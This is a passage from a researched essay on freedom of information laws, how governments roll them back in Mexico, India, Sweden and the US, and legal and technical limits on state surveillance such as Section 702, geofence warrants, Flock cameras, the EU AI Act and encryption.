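Convictions of federal officials, whom the state laws do not cover, showed no matching change, which is the best support for this explanation. The effects were also larger where the press covered government more intensively and where the law made officials personally liable for breaking it. The 20 percent figure in the last row of the table is weaker evidence than the doubling, because convictions would also decline if officials took just as many bribes but learned to keep them out of the files.

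Officials still decide what to release, and they are often the people with something to hide. Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen's *State corruption influences government transparency during elections* (ProMarket, 2026) describes a test of this using nearly 100,000 requests filed between 2010 and 2024 through MuckRock, a website for making them. Many users send the same request to dozens of agencies on the same day, so the researchers could compare how different places treated identical wording. They found that states with more corruption prosecutions rejected more requests, and that stronger freedom of information laws were not systematically associated with less corruption.

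On average, an approaching election did not change the chance that an agency rejected a request or delayed it until after the vote. But in the most corrupt quarter of states, that chance rose by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 37 to 48 percent. ProMarket gives the example of Chicago, where a journalist asked in January 2015 for police video of the killing of a teenager, Laquan McDonald. The city held its election in February and released the video in November, after losing in court.

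*Dark deserts* (Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier, 2025) found that American states with fewer newspapers for their size comply less well with their public records laws. The two may share a cause, such as poverty, but agencies probably also take notice of whether anyone is likely to print what they release.

### A ration card for 25 cents

The clearest demonstration that an FOI law can shift power towards an ordinary person comes from Delhi. Peisakhin and Pinto (2010), in *Is transparency an effective anti‐corruption strategy?*, recruited about 100 slum residents entitled to ration cards, which give the poor cheap or free food. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Shine a light*, one group only applied, a second attached a letter of support from a local charity, and a third paid a middleman a $20 bribe. The fourth followed up with a 25-cent request under India's Right to Information Act, asking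 how far the application had got and how long such applications usually took.

People who paid a bribe got their cards in 82 days on average, and people who sent information requests got theirs in 120. Most of those who did neither were still waiting after a year.

With about 25 people in each group, the exact numbers are rough, but the gap between four months and more than a year is too big to blame on chance. The request seems to have worked because it made one clerk answer for one delay. Indian officials who ignore a request can be personally fined 250 rupees a day. But processing a form threatens nobody in power, so the experiment is better evidence about people's daily dignity than about whether a government can stay in office.

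### Publicity in a one-party state

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested the effects of openness in Vietnam, where voters cannot vote anyone out of office. Working with the online newspaper VietnamNet, they picked 144 of the 463 delegates to the National Assembly at random and gave each a web page with transcripts of their questions to ministers and a scorecard of their activity. Delegates already had reason to be careful. Before the experiment, only about a third of them spoke at all, and only a third of those who spoke criticised top leaders.

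On average, the web pages had no effect, but they seemed to make delegates quieter where many people were online. At an internet subscription rate of about 8 percent, which only the two largest cities reached, profiled delegates asked significantly fewer questions and cut their direct criticism of ministers by more than 12 percent compared with other delegates. Profiled delegates were also about 10 percent less likely to win re-election in 2011, mainly because the party had declined to renominate some of them and moved others to districts that were harder to win.

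In *Sunshine works*, a World Bank reply, Anderson (2013) argues that the same estimates imply a net benefit. More than 80 percent of delegates came from places where so few people were online that the estimated effect was positive, though statistically insignificant, and delegates from better-connected provinces were more critical in general. Anderson is right that the chilling effect depends on a couple of cities, and Malesky and colleagues call that part more speculative. But the re-election result does not depend on internet use. The profiled delegates had won slightly smaller majorities in 2007, which might have made them easier to drop, but the researchers report that their conclusions held after they allowed for such differences.

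The Vietnamese web pages made delegates easier to monitor, including for the party, which had the most power over them. China's rules on open government, in force since 2008, can work similarly. They let citizens demand records mainly from local officials, which gives Beijing an easy way to learn about those officials' misconduct without exposing its own. Openness about subordinates can therefore strengthen a dictator.

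Openness about the country's condition is more dangerous to a ruler. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, whose index scores governments on the economic data they report, found that a dictatorship one standard deviation more transparent ran a 40 to 50 percent higher yearly risk of falling to a revolt or a transition to democracy. The ruler in the earlier example had a 5 percent yearly risk of losing power, with about one point of that coming from uprisings and public pressure. For him, the increase would shorten the time he has an even chance of lasting from about 14 years to 12. This doesn't count the reduced risk of a coup.

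These estimates are associations, and several versions are not statistically significant at the usual level. They also concern published statistics rather than FOI laws. The index correlates at 0.60 with having an FOI law, so many governments score high without a law, or have a law and score low.

### The agencies that escape

In *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act*, the law professor Pozen (2017) argues that the American act burdens the wrong part of the state. Anybody can use it for any purpose, and he says in a Columbia Law School interview, *Transparency Laws’ Ideological Drift*, that commercial requesters outnumber reporters and public-minded researchers. Agencies that protect health or the environment spend money and staff time answering requests, and opponents of regulation use the results, and the delays, to make those agencies look incompetent.

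Security agencies mostly avoid the demands of freedom of information laws. Kwoka, reviewing Pozen's article for the legal site Jotwell, notes that judges defer almost completely when an agency says a record is classified. She adds that officials who fear disclosure grow reluctant to put their thinking in writing. Pozen argues that the law even helps legitimise secrecy, because the public believes it has a right to know and stops asking about what that right excludes.

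If he is right, the act shines most brightly on food inspectors and least on the agencies that collect everyone's phone records.

*The Ecology of Transparency Reloaded* (Kreimer, 2018) replies that critics count denied requests and lost lawsuits individually and so miss how disclosures build on each other. FOI requests work alongside inspectors general, leaks, dissenting officials and a press with the right to publish. Kreimer's evidence comes from the American "war on terror", which he had also examined in *Rays of Sunlight in a Shadow "War"* (2007). In October 2003 the American Civil Liberties Union asked for records on the treatment of prisoners abroad and got almost nothing. In April 2004 somebody leaked the photographs from Abu Ghraib prison. A judge then ordered the government to search properly, and the case eventually produced more than 100,000 pages.

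Disclosure of electronic surveillance followed a similar course. In 2012 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the release of a secret court opinion that had found part of the National Security Agency's collection unconstitutional. The government published it in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leaks began. The lawsuit had identified the opinion and put it before a judge, and the leaks made further secrecy pointless.

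Kreimer and Pozen can both be right about the past, but Kreimer's account is worrying for the future. If FOI law reaches the security agencies only with the help of leakers, inspectors and judges, a government can disable it by removing that help, without amending the act. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one evening in January 2025, and a federal judge who later found the dismissals unlawful declined to reinstate them.

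### How governments undo the laws

The oldest freedom of information law lasted less than six years. The Swedish parliament passed it in December 1766, when parliament was stronger than the crown. The act abolished most censorship, gave people the right to obtain and print official documents, and had the status of a fundamental law, above ordinary statutes. King Gustav III seized power in a coup in August 1772, and his new constitution annulled the fundamental laws passed since 1680. In 1774 he issued a much narrower press act. Sweden restored the right in 1810, after army officers had deposed Gustav's son.

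Mexican politicians recently obstructed their country's access to information law without military force. Mexico passed the federal law in 2002, two years after the party that had governed for seven decades lost the presidency. People filed more than four million requests over twenty years, according to the Bush Center's *Access to information is dealt a blow in Mexico*. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador wanted to close INAI, the institute that oversaw the law, and the Senate disabled it for a time by leaving seats empty. Mexico News Daily reported that from April 2023 INAI had only four of its seven commissioners, one short of a quorum, while thousands of appeals waited. The Supreme Court allowed the four to meet that August.

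Then López Obrador's party, Morena, won the 2024 elections by a huge margin. Congress amended the constitution to abolish INAI, and a new law of March 2025 handed its work to Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), a unit inside the government's anti-corruption ministry. Mexicans can still file requests, but they have lost the outside body that settled disputes over them. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 finds in *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026) that the new law also adds grounds for withholding records.

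*Tribunal obliga a LitioMx a transparentar información que clasificó como reservada* (Sustaita, 2026) cites campaign groups as saying that only 2.4 percent of appeals have gone in requesters' favour since the change. Congress now judges appeals against itself. Vanguardia's *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos* (2026) reports that the internal auditors of its two chambers had received 275 appeals and decided 125, without overturning a single refusal. If one appeal in twenty had merit, an honest reviewer would have about a 1 in 600 chance of rejecting 125 in a row.

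The government defends the change on cost and on INAI's record. The new body runs on 52 percent of the old one's budget, the ministry told Canchola (2026) in *Anticorrupción presume ahorros con nuevo organismo de transparencia*. *INAI no era la mejor institución* (Martínez, 2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum, presenting a new transparency decree in August, said INAI had not been the best institution and recalled corruption there. INAI's scandals would have justified replacing its commissioners, but not letting ministries judge themselves. The change is still spreading through the states. When the State of Mexico closed its own institute this autumn, it left 2,500 requests pending, according to Quadratín Edomex's *Deja desaparición del Infoem 2,500 solicitudes pendientes* (2026).

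India has narrowed its law by amendment. In 2019 parliament let the central government set the pay and terms of the information commissioners, who hear appeals and fine officials who fail to answer requests. The data protection act of 2023 made a bigger change, which took effect in November 2025. Officials could previously withhold personal information only if it had nothing to do with public activity or would invade someone's privacy without good reason. Now they may withhold any personal information. That could include the names of officials who approved a contract, or the ration-card lists that villagers check for people who don't exist.

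The Indian government answers that citizens have a constitutional right to privacy, and that a separate clause still permits disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. Journalists and campaigners have challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court. The act that introduced the amendment also lets the government exempt its own agencies from the privacy rules on grounds such as security and public order. It therefore makes it easier for the state to hold data on citizens, while limiting what they can learn about officials' use of public money.

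The US Freedom of Information Act can be weakened without being repealed. Federal agencies received about 1.5 million requests in the year to September 2024 and ended it with a backlog of about 267,000, a third more than a year earlier. In spring 2025, mass layoffs at the health department eliminated the FOI office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency that tracks epidemics. Staff cuts need no vote in Congress, and a requester who waits three years for an answer loses most of the law's benefit. A government can also move power to a body the law doesn't cover. The Trump administration argued that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team only advised the president and so owed the public no records, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court halted an order requiring the team to explain how it worked.

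Treaties might make repeal harder. The Council of Europe's Tromsø Convention, the first treaty to recognise a general right of access to official documents, has been in force since 2020. But governments can usually withdraw from treaties, and only 17 of the council's 46 members had ratified this one by September 2025, according to UNCAC Coalition's *Celebrating International Universal Access to Information Day 2025* (2025).

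### Chatbots on both sides of the counter

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing a request. Someone who has never read the statute can have a chatbot identify the right agency, cite the right section and draft an appeal if the request is refused. This helps people like the ration-card applicants, who might struggle to write a formal letter. AI has not reduced the work of answering requests nearly as much, because an official still has to find the records and take responsibility for releasing them.

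If machine-written requests added 10 percent to the American federal total and agencies answered no more than before, the backlog would grow by 150,000 requests a year and pass a million within five years. A flood of such requests would also give governments a respectable reason to charge fees, cap requests or demand identification, and those rules would restrict reporters as well as spammers. Britain's law already lets officials refuse requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer.

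Agencies can use the same technology to catch up. In a pilot, the US State Department trained software on its reviewers' past decisions to judge whether 25-year-old diplomatic cables were safe to declassify, and the software agreed with human reviewers at least 97 percent of the time. That figure is less impressive if reviewers release nearly all such cables, because a program that released everything would then score almost as well. Software trained this way would also reproduce any tendency the reviewers had to withhold too much.

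Whoever sets the threshold for redaction has more reason to withhold than to release. An official who releases a secret may lose his job, while one who redacts a harmless paragraph will almost never hear about it, because the requester can't see what was removed. An agency that automates its redactions will therefore tend to set the software to withhold when in doubt. A court or commission could check this by reading the original text of a random sample of redacted pages, but Mexico has just abolished the kind of body that could have done so.

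Officials' use of chatbots has created a new kind of record that people can request. In March 2025 New Scientist used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain the ChatGPT queries of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked why small firms were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year a reporter in Washington State got thousands of pages of chatbot logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. A prompt can show what an official wanted before anyone polished the wording, a stage that used to take place in phone calls or in officials' heads.

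Public access to officials' AI prompts may not last. Officials learned long ago to keep sensitive matters out of email, and they can move their prompts to a personal account or a tool that deletes its history. Governments may also class prompts as internal advice, which many freedom of information laws exempt. The prompts that would reveal the most about surveillance belong to security agencies, whose files the public already could not obtain.

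### Disclosure and the chance of losing office

No study has directly tested whether an FOI law makes rulers easier to remove. In the Swedish and Mexican rollbacks, though, the shift in power came first. Gustav III cut back the press act after he took power, and Morena abolished INAI after it won a commanding majority. A strong FOI law is therefore better regarded as something a secure government can discard than as a barrier to becoming secure.

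Freedom of information laws are useful earlier, while rulers can still lose power. In 2017 Mexican reporters used public audits and information requests to show that federal ministries had passed the equivalent of about $400 million through universities to shell companies. The governing party lost the presidency the next year, with corruption among voters' main complaints. Nobody can say how much the documents contributed, and the winner, López Obrador, went on to campaign against INAI, the transparency institute. But abolishing INAI could not undo its earlier disclosures.

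Dismantling the law also happens in public, which should give people warning. López Obrador proposed closing INAI in early 2021, but the closure took until 2025, after a quorum crisis, a court ruling and a constitutional amendment that most state legislatures had to approve. Yet by the end of July 2026, Sheinbaum's approval rating stood at 75.3 percent, her highest so far, according to SDP Noticias, the news site that published Martínez's report.

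## Can law keep surveillance within limits?

Freedom of information laws are meant to narrow the transparency asymmetry by giving the public more information about the state, and privacy laws by limiting what the state may learn about its citizens. A party strong enough to abolish a transparency institute, as happened in Mexico, can usually repeal a privacy law too. The strength of any limit on surveillance therefore depends on its wording and on who can repeal it, whether it applies to data the state already holds, and whether it covers the security agencies.

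### The ratchet

Alston and Carugati argue that legal limits on surveillance weaken over time even when judges and legislators try to be fair. Officials can adopt a new tool within months, while a correction usually has to wait for a scandal, a lawsuit or a statute. Surveillance powers therefore grow quickly but are cut back late, and only in part.

Legal corrections come late, and most of the arrests and convictions made in the intervening years stand. The corrections restrict future collection but seldom make agencies delete the data they already have. They also fail to keep data within the agency that was allowed to collect it. In Oregon, for example, a lawsuit alleges that the state police let federal immigration officers search state databases for years, despite the state's law against helping them.

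Courts and legislatures can also go too far in protecting privacy, as Alston and Carugati accept. Their main claim is that mistakes in the two directions last for different lengths of time. When a rule gives the state too much, agencies build budgets, contracts and routines around it. When a rule gives the state too little, officials have a standing reason to get it changed. Suppose judges and legislators make $n$ mistakes of equal size, half in each direction. If a share $s$ of the mistakes that favour surveillance lasts, and a share $p$ of those that favour privacy, then the law moves towards surveillance by

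$$\frac{n}{2}\,(s-p)$$

If 40 mistakes are split evenly between surveillance and privacy, and $s$ is 90 percent and $p$ is 50 percent, then 18 mistakes in favour of surveillance survive and 10 in favour of privacy. The law has drifted towards surveillance by eight mistakes, although nobody was biased. If $s$ and $p$ are equal, there is no drift.

The argument therefore needs evidence that $s$ is larger than $p$, but Alston and Carugati offer only limited evidence of this. Their American examples mostly show that corrections were slow. Alston and Carugati don't measure how long rules of each kind have lasted, and some privacy rules have endured. For example, the Supreme Court's 2014 decision that police need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone still stands.

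Alston and Carugati also argue that new technology now arrives so fast that institutions can never catch up. They model this formally in a footnote. If $P(t)$ is the privacy people actually have at time $t$, the ratchet means that $dP/dt$ is negative, and acceleration means that $d^2P/dt^2$ is negative too. They place the danger point where the size of the second derivative exceeds the "throughput of institutional correction". That compares an acceleration with a speed, so it can't be right as written. It is reasonable to think that if institutions can undo only a fixed amount of loss each year and the yearly losses keep growing, the losses must eventually exceed what institutions can undo. But nobody has shown that the amount is fixed.

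A more basic difficulty is that citizens often ask for surveillance. Alston and Carugati's own examples include alerts for abducted children, sex-offender registers and licence-plate readers used to find stolen cars. If most voters want these things, a drift towards surveillance may be democracy working as it should. Alston and Carugati answer that anyone defending the result must show that a majority chose it. This is a fair demand when a programme is secret, because voters could neither support nor oppose it.

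### From the Patriot Act to *Chatrie*

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in October 2001, let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. By 2006 the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, renewed the programme more than thirty times before Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013. Congress replaced it in June 2015 with a system under which the agency had to ask for records linked to particular targets. Under that system the agency still collected more than 434 million records in 2018.

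Public opinion shifted once people knew about the surveillance. In June 2013 the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of Americans thought it acceptable to track phone records to investigate terrorism. By January 2014, 53 percent disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data. The questions differed, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but it suggests that what voters accept when uninformed is a poor guide to what they would choose if they knew the facts.

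As Alston and Carugati say, the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 left the National Security Agency's old bulk phone records in place, but the agency barred its analysts from searching them that November. In 2018 it began deleting every record it had received under the replacement system, because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to hold. It then shut the system down. Congress let the expanded powers of Section 215 of the Patriot Act expire in March 2020 and has not revived them.

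The government did roll back the programme after more than eighteen years, but it may have done so because the programme was nearly useless. In 2014 a federal oversight board could not find one terrorism investigation in which the bulk records had made a concrete difference. Officials will be slower to give up a database that AI can search well.

The courts took even longer to begin protecting records held by companies. In 1976 and 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect information people hand to a bank or a phone company. This "third-party doctrine" survived almost intact until *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, when the Court required a warrant for a week or more of location records from a mobile network.

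The next step came in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant. It required Google to list every phone within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery, at first without names. The police then narrowed the list in two steps, and Google named three people, including Okello Chatrie. Google had been logging his position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

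Six justices held that the police had carried out a search, even though they obtained records of only about two hours of Chatrie's movements. The Court left the warrant's validity to a lower court. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will gain nothing from the ruling, because American courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one. For much the same reason, Timothy Carpenter's conviction stood even after he won in the Supreme Court.

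Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location data onto users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The ruling came ten years after the first warrant, when its main target had already disappeared. Alston and Carugati rightly cite this as an example of technology overtaking the law, but here the change in technology increased privacy.

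| Practice | In use by | First national limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching arrested people's phones without a warrant | About 2004 | 2014 | About 10 years |
| Collecting phone records in bulk | 2006 | 2015 | 9 years |
| Geofence searches | 2016 | 2026 | 10 years |
| Flock's national network of plate readers | 2017 | None | 9 years so far |

Even if the cost of analysing images only halved each year, monitoring every camera in the country would cost about a thousandth as much after ten years.

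### A surveillance power with an expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind the programme in *Clapper*, lets agencies make American companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect the messages Americans send to a target, and the FBI can search the collection for information about Americans without a warrant.

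Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, which works against the ratchet because supporters need a majority to keep the law, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until a majority repeals it. In 2026 supporters secured only short extensions. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported that Congress passed the last of these on 30 April, by 261 votes to 111 in the House. The law expired on 12 June.

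Collection continued after the repeal because the surveillance court had approved a year of it on 17 March, and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they expire. The Brennan Center explains that companies cannot easily refuse, because Yahoo tried to in a similar gap in 2008 and the court ruled against it. Agencies may use the power for nine months after its repeal, and the repeal does not require them to delete what they have gathered.

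After March 2027, US intelligence agencies would need a separate court order for each target. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that two Senate committee chairmen asked the administration in June to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. By issuing one, the president would replace a power that Congress had let lapse.

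Supporters want to revive the law. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that one Republican senator wants to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants it passed by then, because he expects the incoming Democratic majority to insist on "a very different 702". The matter was still unresolved on 18 November.

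The dispute is mostly about the FBI's searches. The Brennan Center lists searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, the kinds of search a ruler would want to use to weaken opponents. By the FBI's count, searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. House Intelligence Committee Democrats point to more than fifty reforms in a 2024 law. But Goitein (2026) told Congress that the FBI has left some searches unrecorded, so the real figure may be much higher. The 2024 law also widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

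CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the FBI should not need a warrant to search Section 702 data because the government already lawfully holds it, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspected tax cheat's returns from the tax agency. But tax law also shows that Congress can limit the use of data already in government hands. After President Nixon's abuse of tax files, Congress in 1976 required a court order before investigators of non-tax crimes could see people's returns. The tax agency nonetheless gave ICE tens of thousands of taxpayers' addresses in 2025, which set off a series of lawsuits. In early 2025 a federal court became the first to require a warrant for searches of Section 702 data. That case was on its second appeal in March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

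A warrant rule would protect only Americans, and it might miss the way agencies are likely to use AI. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says the government wants to run AI on Section 702 data and on data bought from brokers. A rule about searches for a named American is easy to apply when an officer types in a name, but harder when software reads the whole collection and reports which people seem to be organising something.

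### Buying what the police would need a warrant to seize

An agency can avoid the warrant rule by buying data. Phone apps sell their users' locations to brokers, who resell them. The FBI told the Senate in March that it buys such data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Alston and Carugati report that ICE has access to purchased records on drivers' movements in cities that hold about three quarters of the population.

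Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that the reasoning in *Chatrie* should also cover government purchases of data. If people don't give up their privacy by using an ordinary app, it should not matter whether the government paid the app's owner. ICE says the location data it buys carry an advertising code instead of a name or phone number. This is a weak defence because a phone's owner is easy to identify once the data show where it spends its nights and weekdays. But the Court did not rule on purchases, and people who want to sue must first find out that an agency bought their data.

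Congress could settle the matter faster. The House voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to require a court order for agencies' data purchases, but the Senate never took up the bill. A similar proposal failed in this year's fight over Section 702, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) calls for the smaller step of making agencies disclose what they buy.

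When courts are stricter, agencies have more reason to buy data from brokers. In August a federal judge in Mississippi upheld the refusal of four FBI requests for the records of every phone near certain cell towers, Techdirt reported. As long as brokers sell similar information, a ruling like that mainly changes how the FBI gets it.

### Town councils and Flock

The company Flock has about 90,000 licence-plate cameras in some 6,000 American municipalities, according to Alston and Carugati. They record around 20 billion plates a month, or more than two sightings a day for every registered vehicle in the country. Each town buys its own cameras, but police elsewhere can search the pooled records.

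Many Americans like surveillance cameras. A Cleveland newspaper columnist, whom Techdirt quotes to mock him, calls himself "a big fan" of them because they are around when the police aren't.

Some places turned against the system after May 2025, when 404 Media reported that local officers were searching it for immigration enforcement, and that a Texas officer had searched the network nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. An Illinois audit then found that federal border officers had been able to access the state's data despite a state law. Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract, and when the company reinstalled cameras, the city ordered the company to remove them and covered them. Austin, Flagstaff and Cambridge, Massachusetts, also dropped the system. Oregon passed a law on plate readers that took effect in March 2026.

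Councils acted within months, much faster than courts or Congress. But a few dozen cancellations barely shrink a network of 6,000 municipalities, and a driver from Evanston still passes cameras in neighbouring towns. The next council can also sign a new contract. Flock normally deletes records after 30 days, which limits stored data but doesn't affect copies other agencies have already made.

The courts may not help, because *Chatrie* left standing a 1983 decision that let police follow a car on public roads with a hidden radio beeper. But Laperruque and Ringrose think it would be illogical to protect people inside a clinic or a church while letting the police log everyone who goes in and out. A federal judge upheld the camera network in Norfolk, Virginia, in January 2026, but that was before *Chatrie*, so it is still an open question whether courts will allow such networks.

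### Europe's ban on live face recognition

The European Union restricted police use of real-time biometric identification, which in practice mostly means cameras that match passing faces against a watchlist, before its police had widely adopted it. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using it in public places, with three exceptions: looking for missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack; and finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Each exception applies in a country only once its parliament has passed a law allowing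 it.

The ban in the EU's AI Act covers only live identification. The Act treats matching recorded footage as a "high-risk" use with weaker safeguards, so a government that wants to punish protesters can film the crowd and identify people from the footage later. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. If the police also use such a system, the Act covers it, but the public would have to know about the police use to challenge it.

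Hungary tested these rules within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law, aimed at the Budapest Pride march, that let the police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings. Legal scholars argued that this broke the EU AI Act, and part of the dispute was whether Hungary's system counted as real-time. More than 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and the police later announced that they would not pursue the participants, who were probably protected more by the size of the crowd than by the Act.

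Germany's Constitutional Court has gone further than either the Act or the American courts. In February 2023 it struck down state laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg run automated analysis across their databases, in Hesse's case with Palantir software. It reasoned that linking records can reveal so much that it is a new intrusion that needs its own justification, even if the police collected every record lawfully. In 2020 it had ruled that Germany's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, whom an American warrant rule would not protect. Such rulings depend on independent judges. To protect that independence, the German parliament wrote the court's structure into the constitution in December 2024, so changing that structure now takes a two-thirds majority.

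### The case for letting the state see

Limiting surveillance means giving up some of its benefits, which people who write about privacy tend to understate. A review of forty years of studies by Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) found that crime fell by about 13 percent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The drop was mostly in car parks, and there was no clear effect on violence. In Denmark, Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) estimated that adding offenders to the police DNA database reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42 percent. The clearest case is tax, where the American tax agency estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of their wages, which employers also report to it, and about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports.

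These gains came from narrow records about particular facts. None of them required a government to read anyone's messages.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more sweeping case in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far every ball has been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Some small fraction of people would have used it. He concludes that if such a technology appeared, a civilisation might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing. He sketches a world in which everyone wears a device that constantly films and listens.

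The numbers show both the force of the argument and how much it asks for. If $N$ people can cause a catastrophe and each has a yearly chance $q$ of doing so, and surveillance stops a share $c$ of the attempts, the chance of a catastrophe in a year is roughly

$$1 - e^{-Nq(1-c)}$$

If each of a million capable people has a one-in-a-million chance of making a successful attempt in a given year, the risk of at least one success without surveillance is 63 percent a year. Stopping 99 percent of attempts cuts the risk to 1 percent a year, which still adds up to 63 percent over a century. To bring the risk over a century down to 1 percent, the state would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts.

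So Bostrom's argument calls for making citizens almost completely legible to the state, the condition under which entrenchment is most dangerous. He doesn't claim that a black ball is coming, and he recognises that the same machinery could serve a tyrant. Much depends on whether narrower controls would work. If a weapon needs a rare material or a particular machine, governments can watch that instead of everyone. Even if a black ball did come, the argument would support watching would-be bombers but give no reason to hide from the public how many people the system flags, how often it is wrong, or who gave the orders.

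### Answering a question without handing over the file

Some of this conflict may be avoidable. A sniffer dog at an airport can alert an officer to explosives in a suitcase without exposing the owner's other belongings. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for systems that answer a permitted question without revealing the data behind the answer.

A bank-robbery case shows how surveillance could be kept within limits. To find two men who had robbed a string of rural banks in Arizona and Colorado, the FBI collected the records of every phone near four of the banks. It received more than 150,000 numbers while looking for a phone that had been near several of them. "Catching Bandits and Only Bandits" (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) describes a way to find that phone without showing investigators the other numbers.

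It relies on encryption that several agencies can apply in any order with the same result. Suppose the FBI has the secret key $a$ and a court has the secret key $b$. Each phone number $x$ becomes

$$(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a \pmod{m}$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after dividing by $m$. With toy values of $x = 5$, $a = 3$, $b = 7$ and $m = 23$, both routes give 14. A phone near three banks therefore produces the same scrambled value on three lists, and the agencies can spot the repeat without knowing whose number it is. They then unscramble that value alone, which takes both keys. The FBI can't look up the other phones unless the court helps.

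A drug-sniffing dog reveals only whether drugs are present. An AI model could do a similarly limited search for more complicated questions. It could read a suspect's messages, report only whether they discuss a particular crime, and keep nothing, whereas a police officer can't forget what he has read.

The weakness is that somebody decides which questions to permit. In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos against a list of known child-abuse images before they reached its cloud storage, and reveal an account's matches only after about thirty of them. Critics pointed out that a government could order the company to add other images, such as protest posters. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. The mathematics would have protected everyone whose photos were not on the list, whatever the list contained. A ruler who controlled both the list and the courts could use such a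 system to find dissidents while claiming that nobody's privacy had suffered.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company that carries a message can't read it or hand over a readable copy. When an American grand jury demanded data from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only the times when the account was created and last connected. Many of these systems also use a fresh key for each message, so a stolen key exposes only a small part of a conversation.

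End-to-end encryption limits mass spying well because a government that wants the contents of messages has to go after one target at a time, so a shortage of labour again limits some of its spying. Depending on the service, the government can often still get records of who contacted whom, as well as backups if a company holds their keys. AI would also weaken the protection if it made phones easier to break into.

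Governments have pressed for access to encrypted data. Leading cryptographers argue that any access built for the police would weaken everyone's security. Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users. Russia and China block many privacy tools. American prosecutors have charged developers of such tools, and in August 2025 they won a partial conviction of a founder of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments.

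### Who can undo each limit

| Limit | Who can undo it | Reaches stored data? | Covers security agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants for phone location | The Supreme Court; agencies can sidestep it by buying | No | Unsettled for foreign intelligence |
| Expiry date on Section 702 | A majority in Congress, with the president's signature | No | Yes |
| A town's cancellation of Flock | The next council | Only the town's own records | No |
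| EU ban on live identification | The EU's legislature, but no single government | Barely | No |
| German constitutional rulings | A later court, or a two-thirds majority | Yes | Yes |
| Structured transparency | Whoever chooses the questions or holds all the keys | Yes, if no readable copy exists | Only if they agree to use it |
| End-to-end encryption | A government can ban it, but that does not unlock old messages | Yes | Yes |

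A government that controls the legislature, the courts and the police can undo every limit in the table that officials enforce. The EU ban would legally outlast one hostile government, but Hungary's law shows how little it may restrain police in practice. Encryption holds up better because a new government can't decrypt its predecessor's ciphertext by passing a law. It also can't retrieve records that nobody kept, as police now find when they send Google a geofence warrant. It can start collecting again, but that takes time, and it begins without a history of who met whom.

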